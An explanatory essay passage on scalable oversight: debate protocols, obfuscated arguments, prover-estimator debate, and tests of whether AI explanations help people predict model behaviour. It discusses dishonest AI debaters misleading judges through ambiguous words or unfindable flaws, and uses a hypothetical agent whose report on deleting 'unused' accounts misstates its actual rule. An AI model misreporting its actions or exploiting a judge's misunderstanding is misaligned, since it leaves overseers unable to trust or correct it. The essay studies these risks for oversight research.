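One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions and letting the challenger win whenever the two answers differ. Another pointed out that Ben and his partner could agree to always say "yes". The second reader compared the situation to a game in which someone guesses a word you have in mind. You could cheat by having no fixed word and making each answer fit the earlier ones. The guesser might never catch you with yes-or-no questions, but your partner would give you away if she had to name the word from your notes.

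### Inconsistency in honest answers

The reader who suggested yes-or-no questions also saw that the challenger could ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest teammates might well disagree about it. Copies of an AI can also disagree, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If each copy of an honest debater has a 95% chance of giving a particular answer to an obscure question, the chance that ten copies don't all agree is about 40%. A dishonest opponent who can choose which answers to quote could then present the contradiction as evidence of lying. The judge would have to decide whether the contradiction matters to the argument, which is the kind of judgement the format was supposed to spare her.

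### Words that the judge understands differently

Cross-examination checks whether a debater means the same thing by its words at different points in the debate, but not whether the judge understands those words the same way.

Suppose every copy says an account is "unused" if it has had no session for 90 days. The administrator takes "session" to mean any use of the database, but the agent means a login through the web page, which excludes the reports a colleague runs every morning through a separate program. The copies' answers are consistent, but the administrator still misunderstands what "unused" means.

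An honest opponent could explain this, but may have no reason to notice it. Two debaters built from the same model probably understand "session" in the same way, and the picture-matching experiments suggest that two AIs can understand each other very well when a person doesn't understand them. The judge's instructions make this worse, because she should assume that at least one debater is completely honest and so accept anything the two agree on. If both say that the agent removed only accounts without a session, she will accept the claim according to her own understanding of "session".

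Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. A reader gave the example "Are viruses alive?", where the right answer depends on what "alive" means, which cross-examining the debaters can't settle. The team had already dropped several physics puzzles because they turned out to be underspecified, with a reasonable case for a second answer. In later experiments, it gave the debaters a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and said what the question meant without seeing the debate.

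### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debater can also mislead a judge with an unambiguous argument. Barnes once argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. For the wrong side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, because it would allow a perpetual-motion machine, but she couldn't say which step was at fault. Under the rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

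The team later found that dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for all the physics questions it was using. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and say that each range is empty. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which, and asking what "range" or "factor" means doesn't help.

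Their 2025 proposal changes what the opponent has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim for the next round and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. If the prover bet in the right direction, it earns more the further off the estimate was.

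In a simplified version of the example, exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being empty. If the prover picks an empty range, the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range again in the same way, the next error is at most about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

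The guarantee for honest provers depends on a condition called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*. Suppose that two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of these favourable studies to remove the majority. If they picked them at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly disappear, so *ρ* = 4. Now suppose that a proof has 100 steps, which must all be correct. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so *ρ* = 100. The protocol suits the first kind of argument much better than the second.

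If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even when both debaters know the answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, since dishonest provers still lose on average. The honest prover also has to know the answers to its own subclaims, and the estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a round. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier preprint's main theorem. The guarantees hold on average, not for every question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees, but for the same class of stable problems.

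Prover-estimator debate loses the protection of cross-examination. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out that a prover could define the same term differently in different subclaims, and that human judges who see only the last claim might not notice. In the prime-number debate, a judge who has to decide only whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 may count 5 and 7 and say yes, without ever learning that the prover had already counted 5. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two methods.

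### Ambiguity in recent debate experiments

Debate experiments since then have mainly measured whether judges reach the right answer, and counts of how often a debate depended on the meaning of a word are hard to find. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, touch on this problem but try to remove it with a rule. Across their five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

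Their worry was almost the opposite of the OpenAI team's. Developers train models to be truthful, so a model that has to defend a false claim might use ambiguous wording to move towards the true one. The two debaters would then appear to disagree while saying much the same thing. To prevent this, the rule required each debater to stay consistent with a broader position, such as the claim that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The rule keeps the debaters' positions distinct but doesn't show how often they would have exploited the wording without it.

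The debates raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single expert who argued for one answer didn't help. That is still far below the 90% the OpenAI team was aiming for. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

Another approach is to have the experts find out what they disagree about. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI consultants with different answers look for the premise, inference or subquestion on which their disagreement depended. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. Weaker AI judges who read these discussions were right 62% of the time, compared with 49% for standard debates. The method assumes that the consultants are honest. It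 could well reveal that two consultants disagreed only because they were using a word in different senses, but once they agreed on a sense, neither would have a reason to ask whether the judge used the word that way too.

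## Testing an explanation by predicting the AI's next answers

A prediction test can show that a judge or other overseer has misunderstood an explanation. She reads the explanation, uses it to predict what the AI system will do in other cases, and compares her predictions with what the system does.

Suppose the administrator reads that the agent removes unused accounts, then predicts what it would do with three more. She expects it to delete an account that nobody ever logged in to, but keep one whose owner logged in yesterday and one with a single login two years ago. When she runs the agent on a copy of the database, it also deletes the account with the two-year-old login. She has found the misunderstanding by observing the agent's behavior rather than reading more of its explanations, and she didn't have to suspect beforehand that "unused" was ambiguous.

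This test measures simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the system's output on other inputs.

### From an explanation to a score

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, worked out how to score explanations written in ordinary language. They call the property they score counterfactual simulatability. A "counterfactual" here is another input to which the explanation seems to apply. First, a model answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then writes several related questions. For each one, a person infers from the explanation what the first model would answer, or sets the question aside if the explanation doesn't settle it. Finally, the first model answers the questions.

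Let *C*\* be the set of questions for which the person could make a prediction, *h*(*x*′) her prediction for question *x*′, and *o*(*x*′) the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of her predictions that were right:

precision = (1 ÷ |*C*\*|) × Σ **1**[*h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)]

The sum runs over the questions in *C*\*, and **1**[…] is 1 when the prediction matches the answer and 0 when it doesn't.

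For example, a model answers "yes" to "Do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with this explanation, using starfish as the test case. The table adds more animals and some invented answers.

| Question | Prediction from the explanation | Model's answer | Match |
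|---|---|---|---|
| Do sharks swim? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Do seals swim? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Do squid swim? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Do starfish swim? | Yes | No | 0 |
| Do corals swim? | Yes | No | 0 |
| Do eagles swim? | None possible | – | Left out |

Three of the five predictions are right, so precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The model correctly answers that starfish and corals don't swim, but the explanation still scores badly because it misleads the reader about the model's answers.

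An explanation could reach perfect precision by applying to almost nothing, so Chen and colleagues also measure generality, or how varied the predictable questions are:

generality = 1 − the average of α(*x*′, *x*″) over all pairs of questions in *C*\*

Here α measures how similar two questions are. It can be calculated by dividing the number of content words they share by the total number of different content words in the pair. "Do sharks swim?" and "Do seals swim?" share one word (swim) out of three (sharks, seals, swim), so α is 1/3. Every other pair in the table gives the same value, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. By this measure, sharks are as different from seals as from corals. A high generality score therefore doesn't guarantee that the questions include the cases on which two readings of the explanation would disagree.

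People often disagree about what an explanation implies. Chen and colleagues told people to predict an answer only if it followed from the explanation, and to fill any gaps with their own general knowledge. For example, from "Omnivores can use chopsticks", a person may infer that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, since pigs are omnivores. If the model treats pigs as herbivores, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. A failed prediction can therefore come from a disagreement about facts, even when the person and the model interpret every word the same way.

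### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

When GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, it said yes and explained that people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

Such failures were common in 2023. On multi-step yes-or-no questions, people's predictions matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time and GPT-4's between 81% and 84% of the time. On a second task, in which the models chose the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 made the predictions because people often disagreed about what the explanations implied. Its predictions matched GPT-3.5's answers about 86% of the time and GPT-4's about 92% of the time. Overall, predictions were no more accurate when the models wrote their explanations before answering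 than when they wrote them afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect a bad explanation. They made each model justify the answer it had not chosen, which cut precision from 83% to 38%.

Their most important finding for an overseer is that the plausibility of an explanation, which people rated by its factual correctness and logical coherence, had almost no relationship to its precision. The correlation was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement between two people rating the same explanation was much higher, at 0.39, so careless ratings can't account for the result. If the administrator approves the reports that seem most sensible to her, and the developer trains the agent on her approvals, the reports may become more convincing without making the agent any more predictable.

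### Predicting longer answers

Nobody can predict a whole news summary word for word, so Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into separate points. If one point is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that a summary of a report on the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics will mention the ceremony, whatever the wording. Precision is the share of these predicted points that appear in the model's output on the new input.

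They tested this on news summaries and on replies to medical questions from the public. Student annotators found 81% to 89% of the points in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, but only 51% to 59% in its medical replies. A larger automated test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 found 66% to 93% for news and 46% to 66% for medicine. The medical explanations were also less general (about 0.2, compared with 0.5 or more for news), since advice about a runny nose that has lasted three months applies to few other patients.

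Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than they explain conclusions that draw on stored knowledge. A small addition to a medical question can change the right advice. A model might tell a patient with chest pain during exercise to warm up longer, but if he adds that he has started taking a caffeine supplement, the model may tell him to stop the supplement.

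The comparison has problems, though. The prompts asked for abstract explanations of the summaries and specific ones of the medical advice, which could account for much of the difference. GPT-4 Turbo also split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. Almost any competent news summary includes the key event, so a reader could have predicted its inclusion without an explanation.

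### Why the first prediction has to come before the explanation

In the aquatic animals example, suppose a reader has seen only the model's answer that dolphins swim. If she guesses "yes" every time, she gets three of the five questions right, the same as she would with the explanation. If she knows marine biology and assumes the model's answers will be correct, she gets all five right. Then she reads that all aquatic animals swim, follows the rule as instructed, and drops to three. A precision of 0.6 could therefore mean that the explanation made no difference to her accuracy or that it lowered it. To find out which, researchers have to record her predictions both before and after she reads the explanation.

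In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this question with 28 people. Each participant saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

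The explanations made people much more confident but hardly any more accurate. Making a second prediction may raise confidence by itself, though, and no group made two predictions without an explanation. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their picture-classification study. An administrator who feels surer after reading a report should predict a few of the AI's answers before relying on that confidence.

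The participants' notes suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a national programme that gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. A participant used that criterion to work out what GPT-4 would say about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. This detail was persuasive but didn't determine GPT-4's answer about police work, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

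Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it declined to answer some of them. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a model is therefore poor evidence that a human overseer would gain as much.

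Results also varied with the kind of follow-up question. Hong and Roth wrote some questions by changing one aspect of the original, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds" or a car with a sports car, and had language models write others. People's predictions improved by six points when the new question included extra background facts, but got slightly worse on questions GPT-3.5 wrote. With 100 predictions for each kind of question, these differences are too small to show which kind is best.

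### A larger test with newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the gain for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If predictions are already 90% accurate, an explanation can add at most ten points, so they divide the improvement by the most it could have been:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

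If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it reduces errors by a third, a normalised gain of 33% (0.10 ÷ 0.30).

The models classified short profiles, for instance deciding whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. Five other models then predicted how each model would classify a second profile that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. They made these predictions for 7,000 pairs of profiles, with and without the explanation of the first classification. On average, every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%.

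Explanations helped on average, but between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The normalised gain on moral dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes.

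Most of the remaining errors don't come from random variation in the models' answers. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78%, whereas the predictors given explanations reached 36%.

This is the best evidence here that a recent model's explanations help predict what it will do next. But no people took part, and the profiles were tidy lists of features with two possible answers, whereas the administrator's agent writes open-ended reports about a messy database. The evidence from human participants is much weaker, because it comes from one small study of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

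### Explanations in the model's words and in measured influences

A reader could also use explanations other than the model's own account. In feature attribution, researchers change parts of the input and measure how the output changes to find which parts had the most influence. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth turned such measurements into sentences and compared them with explanations the models wrote themselves.

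Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or said that the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of the earlier answer. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

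| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Measured influences, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

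The reasoning the models wrote before answering was far more useful than the justifications they wrote afterwards. Earlier studies had found little difference between the two, so the advantage may depend on the task. Here, the reasoning often repeated facts from the passage that were also relevant to the second question. In one case, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when the Eastern office was founded, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

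To see how much of the benefit was specific to the model, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage or the task. That may be enough for someone who wants to predict the next answer, but she learns less about how this model works than she might infer from the 24-point gain.

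The fluent rewrites give reason to be wary of polished reports. GPT-4o-mini received only the measured influences and could add nothing, yet its sentences helped far less than the stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence. Hong and Roth conclude that fluency doesn't make an explanation more useful for prediction. The rewriting may also have lost detail, since each explanation had to be one concise sentence.

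### A predictive explanation need not be faithful

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) points out that faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a correct account of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested restricted kinds of explanation by checking whether a model behaved consistently with them. For example, if a model names the words that mattered to its answer, researchers can remove those words and see whether the answer changes. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy see no reason to place more trust in free-form explanations, which such checks can't cover.

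Mayne and colleagues use prediction to test faithfulness, because they hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related outputs. Chen and colleagues treat faithfulness and usefulness for prediction as separate properties. In their extreme example, a model's full list of weights is perfectly faithful, since it *is* the process that produced the answer, but no person could predict anything from reading it. Similarly, the word-level attributions in the June study identify parts of the input that measurably affected the answer, but they gave GPT-5-mini almost no help in making predictions.

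An explanation can also help predictors without describing how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by an outside model that had given the same answer but had no information about how the first model had reached it. Predictors did slightly better with the model's own explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's, and for the other four families the difference was 1.7 to 3 points. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the outsider's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, although they couldn't have been reports of what went on inside the first model.

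The agent that says it checks for 90 days without a login, but actually looks for "temp" in account names, could pass a prediction test in the same way if most of the test accounts fit both rules.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions the assumption behind many tests of faithfulness that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. One language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. A single mismatch between an explanation and a later answer is therefore weak evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. The administrator should run a surprising case several times before she decides what it means.

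### Teaching a chess concept without words

An AI system can also convey a concept through examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked for concepts in the program that top players might not know, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters using only positions and moves. This avoided the ambiguity that could come from describing the concepts in words.

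To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rated clearly worse. Each line produces activations inside the program. They searched for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one:

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations for the two lines, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the activations were (2, 1) for the preferred line and (1, 3) for the rejected one, the weights (1, 0) would give scores of 2 and 1. The method favours weights that are mostly zero, so each concept depends on only a few of the numbers in the activations. The positions that score highest on *v* serve as examples of the concept.

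Many such lists of weights mean nothing to a chess player, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first was teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's moves in these positions and trained it on some of the examples. The examples had taught it something specific if it then agreed with the final version more often in other positions for the same concept, and if it improved more than it did after training on unrelated positions.

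The second filter was novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from human games, and found the main patterns in each set. They counted a concept as novel if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of patterns in the human games. This shows that the concept is unusual in recorded human play, though a grandmaster might still know it and rarely have had a chance to use it.

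The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved a set of positions on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Schut and colleagues scored only the first and last stages. All four grandmasters scored higher in the last stage than in the first.

Solving a new position is a stronger check than repeating the moves the players had just seen, because a player has to apply the idea to a case she hasn't studied. It is also a kind of prediction test, since the solution is the move that AlphaZero would play.

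However, four people are too few to show much. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse for reasons unrelated to AlphaZero, all four would still have improved about one time in 16. They may also have warmed up, got used to AlphaZero's general style or met easier positions in the last stage. A control group of grandmasters who studied positions for unrelated concepts would have helped to rule these out. The study included such a comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero but not for the people. Schut and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn something from an AI's examples alone, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts or whether a less expert player could learn them.

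### Right predictions from the wrong concept

A grandmaster might find AlphaZero's move for a different reason. AlphaZero might move a knight because of a weakness that will matter 20 moves later, while she moves it to protect a pawn. She would get a perfect score despite understanding the position differently. In any prediction test, a correct answer shows only that two concepts agree on that case, while the administrator wants to know whether they will agree on the next one.

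How worrying this is depends on how the tester chooses the cases. Suppose the database has 5,000 accounts, and the administrator and the agent apply "unused" differently to the 171 (3.4%) that have been idle for 90 days but have had at least one login. If she tests her predictions on 20 accounts picked at random, there is about a 50% chance (0.966²⁰) that none of the 171 is among them. She could well score 20 out of 20 and conclude that she and the agent mean the same thing. With 100 random accounts, that chance falls to about 3%. But testing a single well-chosen account, such as the auditor's, would reveal the disagreement.

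Varied and unusual cases therefore narrow down the possible misunderstandings much faster than additional ordinary cases. A seasonal worker's account, an account that only an automated program uses, and an account created this morning would each rule out some ways of misunderstanding "unused". If the administrator predicts the AI's answers correctly for all of these, any remaining misunderstanding must be rather unusual.

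Mayne and colleagues warn that if a case is too far from the original, predicting the answer becomes a test of the model's knowledge. They take an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include. Mayne and colleagues therefore took all their cases from real data and changed at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic, but it could also leave out the rare case in which two concepts give different answers.

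The person choosing the cases also has to think of the right ones. An administrator who could already imagine someone calling an account with a login "unused" would hardly need the test. Language models can write hundreds of questions, but Chen and colleagues concede that theirs most likely missed some relevant ones. The test would depend less on any one person's understanding if the cases came from the real database and from colleagues with different jobs.

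Follow-up questions could help here too. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation in isolation but suggest letting people ask them, which is close to the agentic interpretability that Kim and colleagues propose. The administrator could ask about each failed prediction, correct her idea of the rule and predict again on new accounts. But however many predictions she gets right, they can't distinguish two meanings that agree on every case she tests.

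## Words that models use differently from people

A conceptual pact is an agreement between two speakers on how to refer to something. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people and AI models agree on new words, or neologisms, on a much larger scale. They assume that people and models divide the world into different concepts, so that even a model's idea of high-quality code differs from ours. They argue that we therefore need words both for human concepts that models lack and for model concepts that we lack.

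### The case for new words

In 2017, OpenAI found a single number inside a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept behind it sentiment_M, with *M* for machine. Researchers who use a familiar label are more likely to assume that the model's concept is the same as their own, so the new label reminds them to find out where the two differ. A new word also has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys little information.

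One objection to new words is that a longer description in ordinary words would do. The administrator and the agent don't need a new word for "accounts with no login in the past 90 days". Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas people who have the word "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it is far from proving the claim in the paper's title. An overseer who has to understand one word in one report may be better off with the long description, because she can use it to find the accounts to check.

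Others expect the gap to close by itself as models improve, since each generation has handled human language better than the last. Hewitt and colleagues reply that one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's response drastically, and that models which surpass people will have more concepts that we lack. They mention the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and nobody has yet explained it as a general idea. A third group would rather map a model's whole mechanism than name its concepts. The reply to them is that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand how the system works as a whole.

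People can have a name for a concept without understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues also point out. In an early experiment, they trained a word, good_M, to stand for whatever Gemma, an open model from Google, rates as a good answer. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good_M", Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good_M", it refused and talked about hazardous ingredients. On average, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good_M" ones and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good_M" ones. So the word has some effect, but a person still has to work out Gemma's standard from the answers.

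### Training a single word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method in much more detail, mainly on the small model Gemma 3 4B. They first added a new word to the model's vocabulary and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single". They then added a request to each of 700 questions, such as "Give me a ~flattery answer", where "~flattery" is the new word. The model treats this word as a single unit, so it can't infer the meaning from the letters. They paired each question with an answer that showed the concept and one of the model's usual answers.

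Training adjusts the numbers in the new embedding so that the first answer becomes more probable and the second less so. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so anyone who leaves the new word out of a prompt still gets the original model. The training data never describes the concept, so the word comes to mean whatever makes the first kind of answer likely.

There were seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusals and answers in a single sentence. To score a word on 100 new questions, Hewitt and colleagues calculate how far it moves the model from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples:

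score = (*x* − *b*) ÷ (*t* − *b*)

Here *b* is the average for the model's usual answers, *t* is the average for the training examples, and *x* is the average when the prompt contains the word. For example, Gemma's usual answers average 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples average 1.2. A word that reduces Gemma's average to 7 sentences scores (7 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9), or 86%.

The trained words averaged 92%. They were less reliable in sentences unlike those used in training. On five of the concepts, the average fell from 101% to 75% when the request was worded differently, for example as "Answer in a ~flattery manner". Training on 16 wordings, including negated ones, raised it to 96%.

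A stronger model may not need the training. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples in the prompt instead, Gemma scored 46% on the same five concepts, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96%. The administrator can't change the agent's embeddings, but she could list in the prompt ten accounts that she would call "dormant" and ten that she wouldn't, and use the word from then on.

### Asking the model what the word means

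After the training, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what the new words meant. They call its answers self-verbalizations. Gemma's definition of the word for incorrect answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The training had included only examples, so it is surprising that Gemma could answer at all.

Such a description could still be made up, so they check it with plug-in evaluation, which puts the description into the prompt in place of the new word and scores the resulting answers with the same formula. If the description captures what the word does, behaviour should change about as much as it did with the new word.

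The administrator could test whether the agent's definition of an ordinary word matches how it uses the word. On one copy of the database, she tells the agent to delete "the unused accounts", and it deletes 212. She asks what "unused" means, and it answers "no login for 90 days". On a second copy, she tells it to delete the accounts with no login for 90 days. If it deletes the same 212, the definition passes. If the agent had been selecting names that contain "temp", the two lists would probably differ and the definition would fail.

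Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into a single instruction. They also tested single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested. The table gives the scores.

| Concept | Usual answers → training examples | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 778 → 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 787 → 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
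| Single sentence | 42.9 → 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% → 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 → 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 1.3 → 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 → 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma largely failed to describe the word that made it use "like" as often as possible. It said such answers had "a focus on individual elements" and offered the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", while filling its replies with "like". The word's embedding was initially that of "single", which probably explains the synonyms. Training changed how Gemma wrote but had little effect on how it described the word.

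Even the 32% may not reflect what Gemma knew about the word. The condensed instruction mentions using "like" often, but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the habit in Gemma's replies. The same could be true of flattery. In one reply, Gemma called its flattering answers "almost robotic" and overly formal, but other replies were full of compliments, and the final instruction to compliment the user scored 100%. A high score therefore shows that the instruction works, but not that Gemma could have written it from its own understanding of the word.

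The 127% for wrong answers is also less impressive than it looks. The training examples came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers, but the instruction that Gemini condensed from Gemma's replies was to respond with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. These are different concepts, and a person who needed a plausible false answer for a quiz would notice the difference. The score can't separate them because it measures only how wrong the answers are, and a judge will rate both kinds as very wrong. A second measure, such as whether the answer is a grammatical sentence, would probably have separated them.

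A description can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Gemma's synonyms for the long-answer word began with "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy", which any reader would accept. But asking for a "detailed" answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter, at 733 words instead of 778, and "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap. Even the trained word closed only 36%, so Gemma may have trouble writing answers much longer than usual.

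### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The idea of plugging descriptions back in came from an informal experiment with the single-sentence word. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms, it wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", made up a pronunciation, and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and several others.

They nevertheless tried adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap by the formula above. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu, for example, ends "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

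Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem odd or unrelated to people but have much the same effect on a model as the words they replace. Requests for an "identical" answer cut Gemma's replies from 787 words to 381, and requests for an "unrivaled" answer made it noticeably more flattering.

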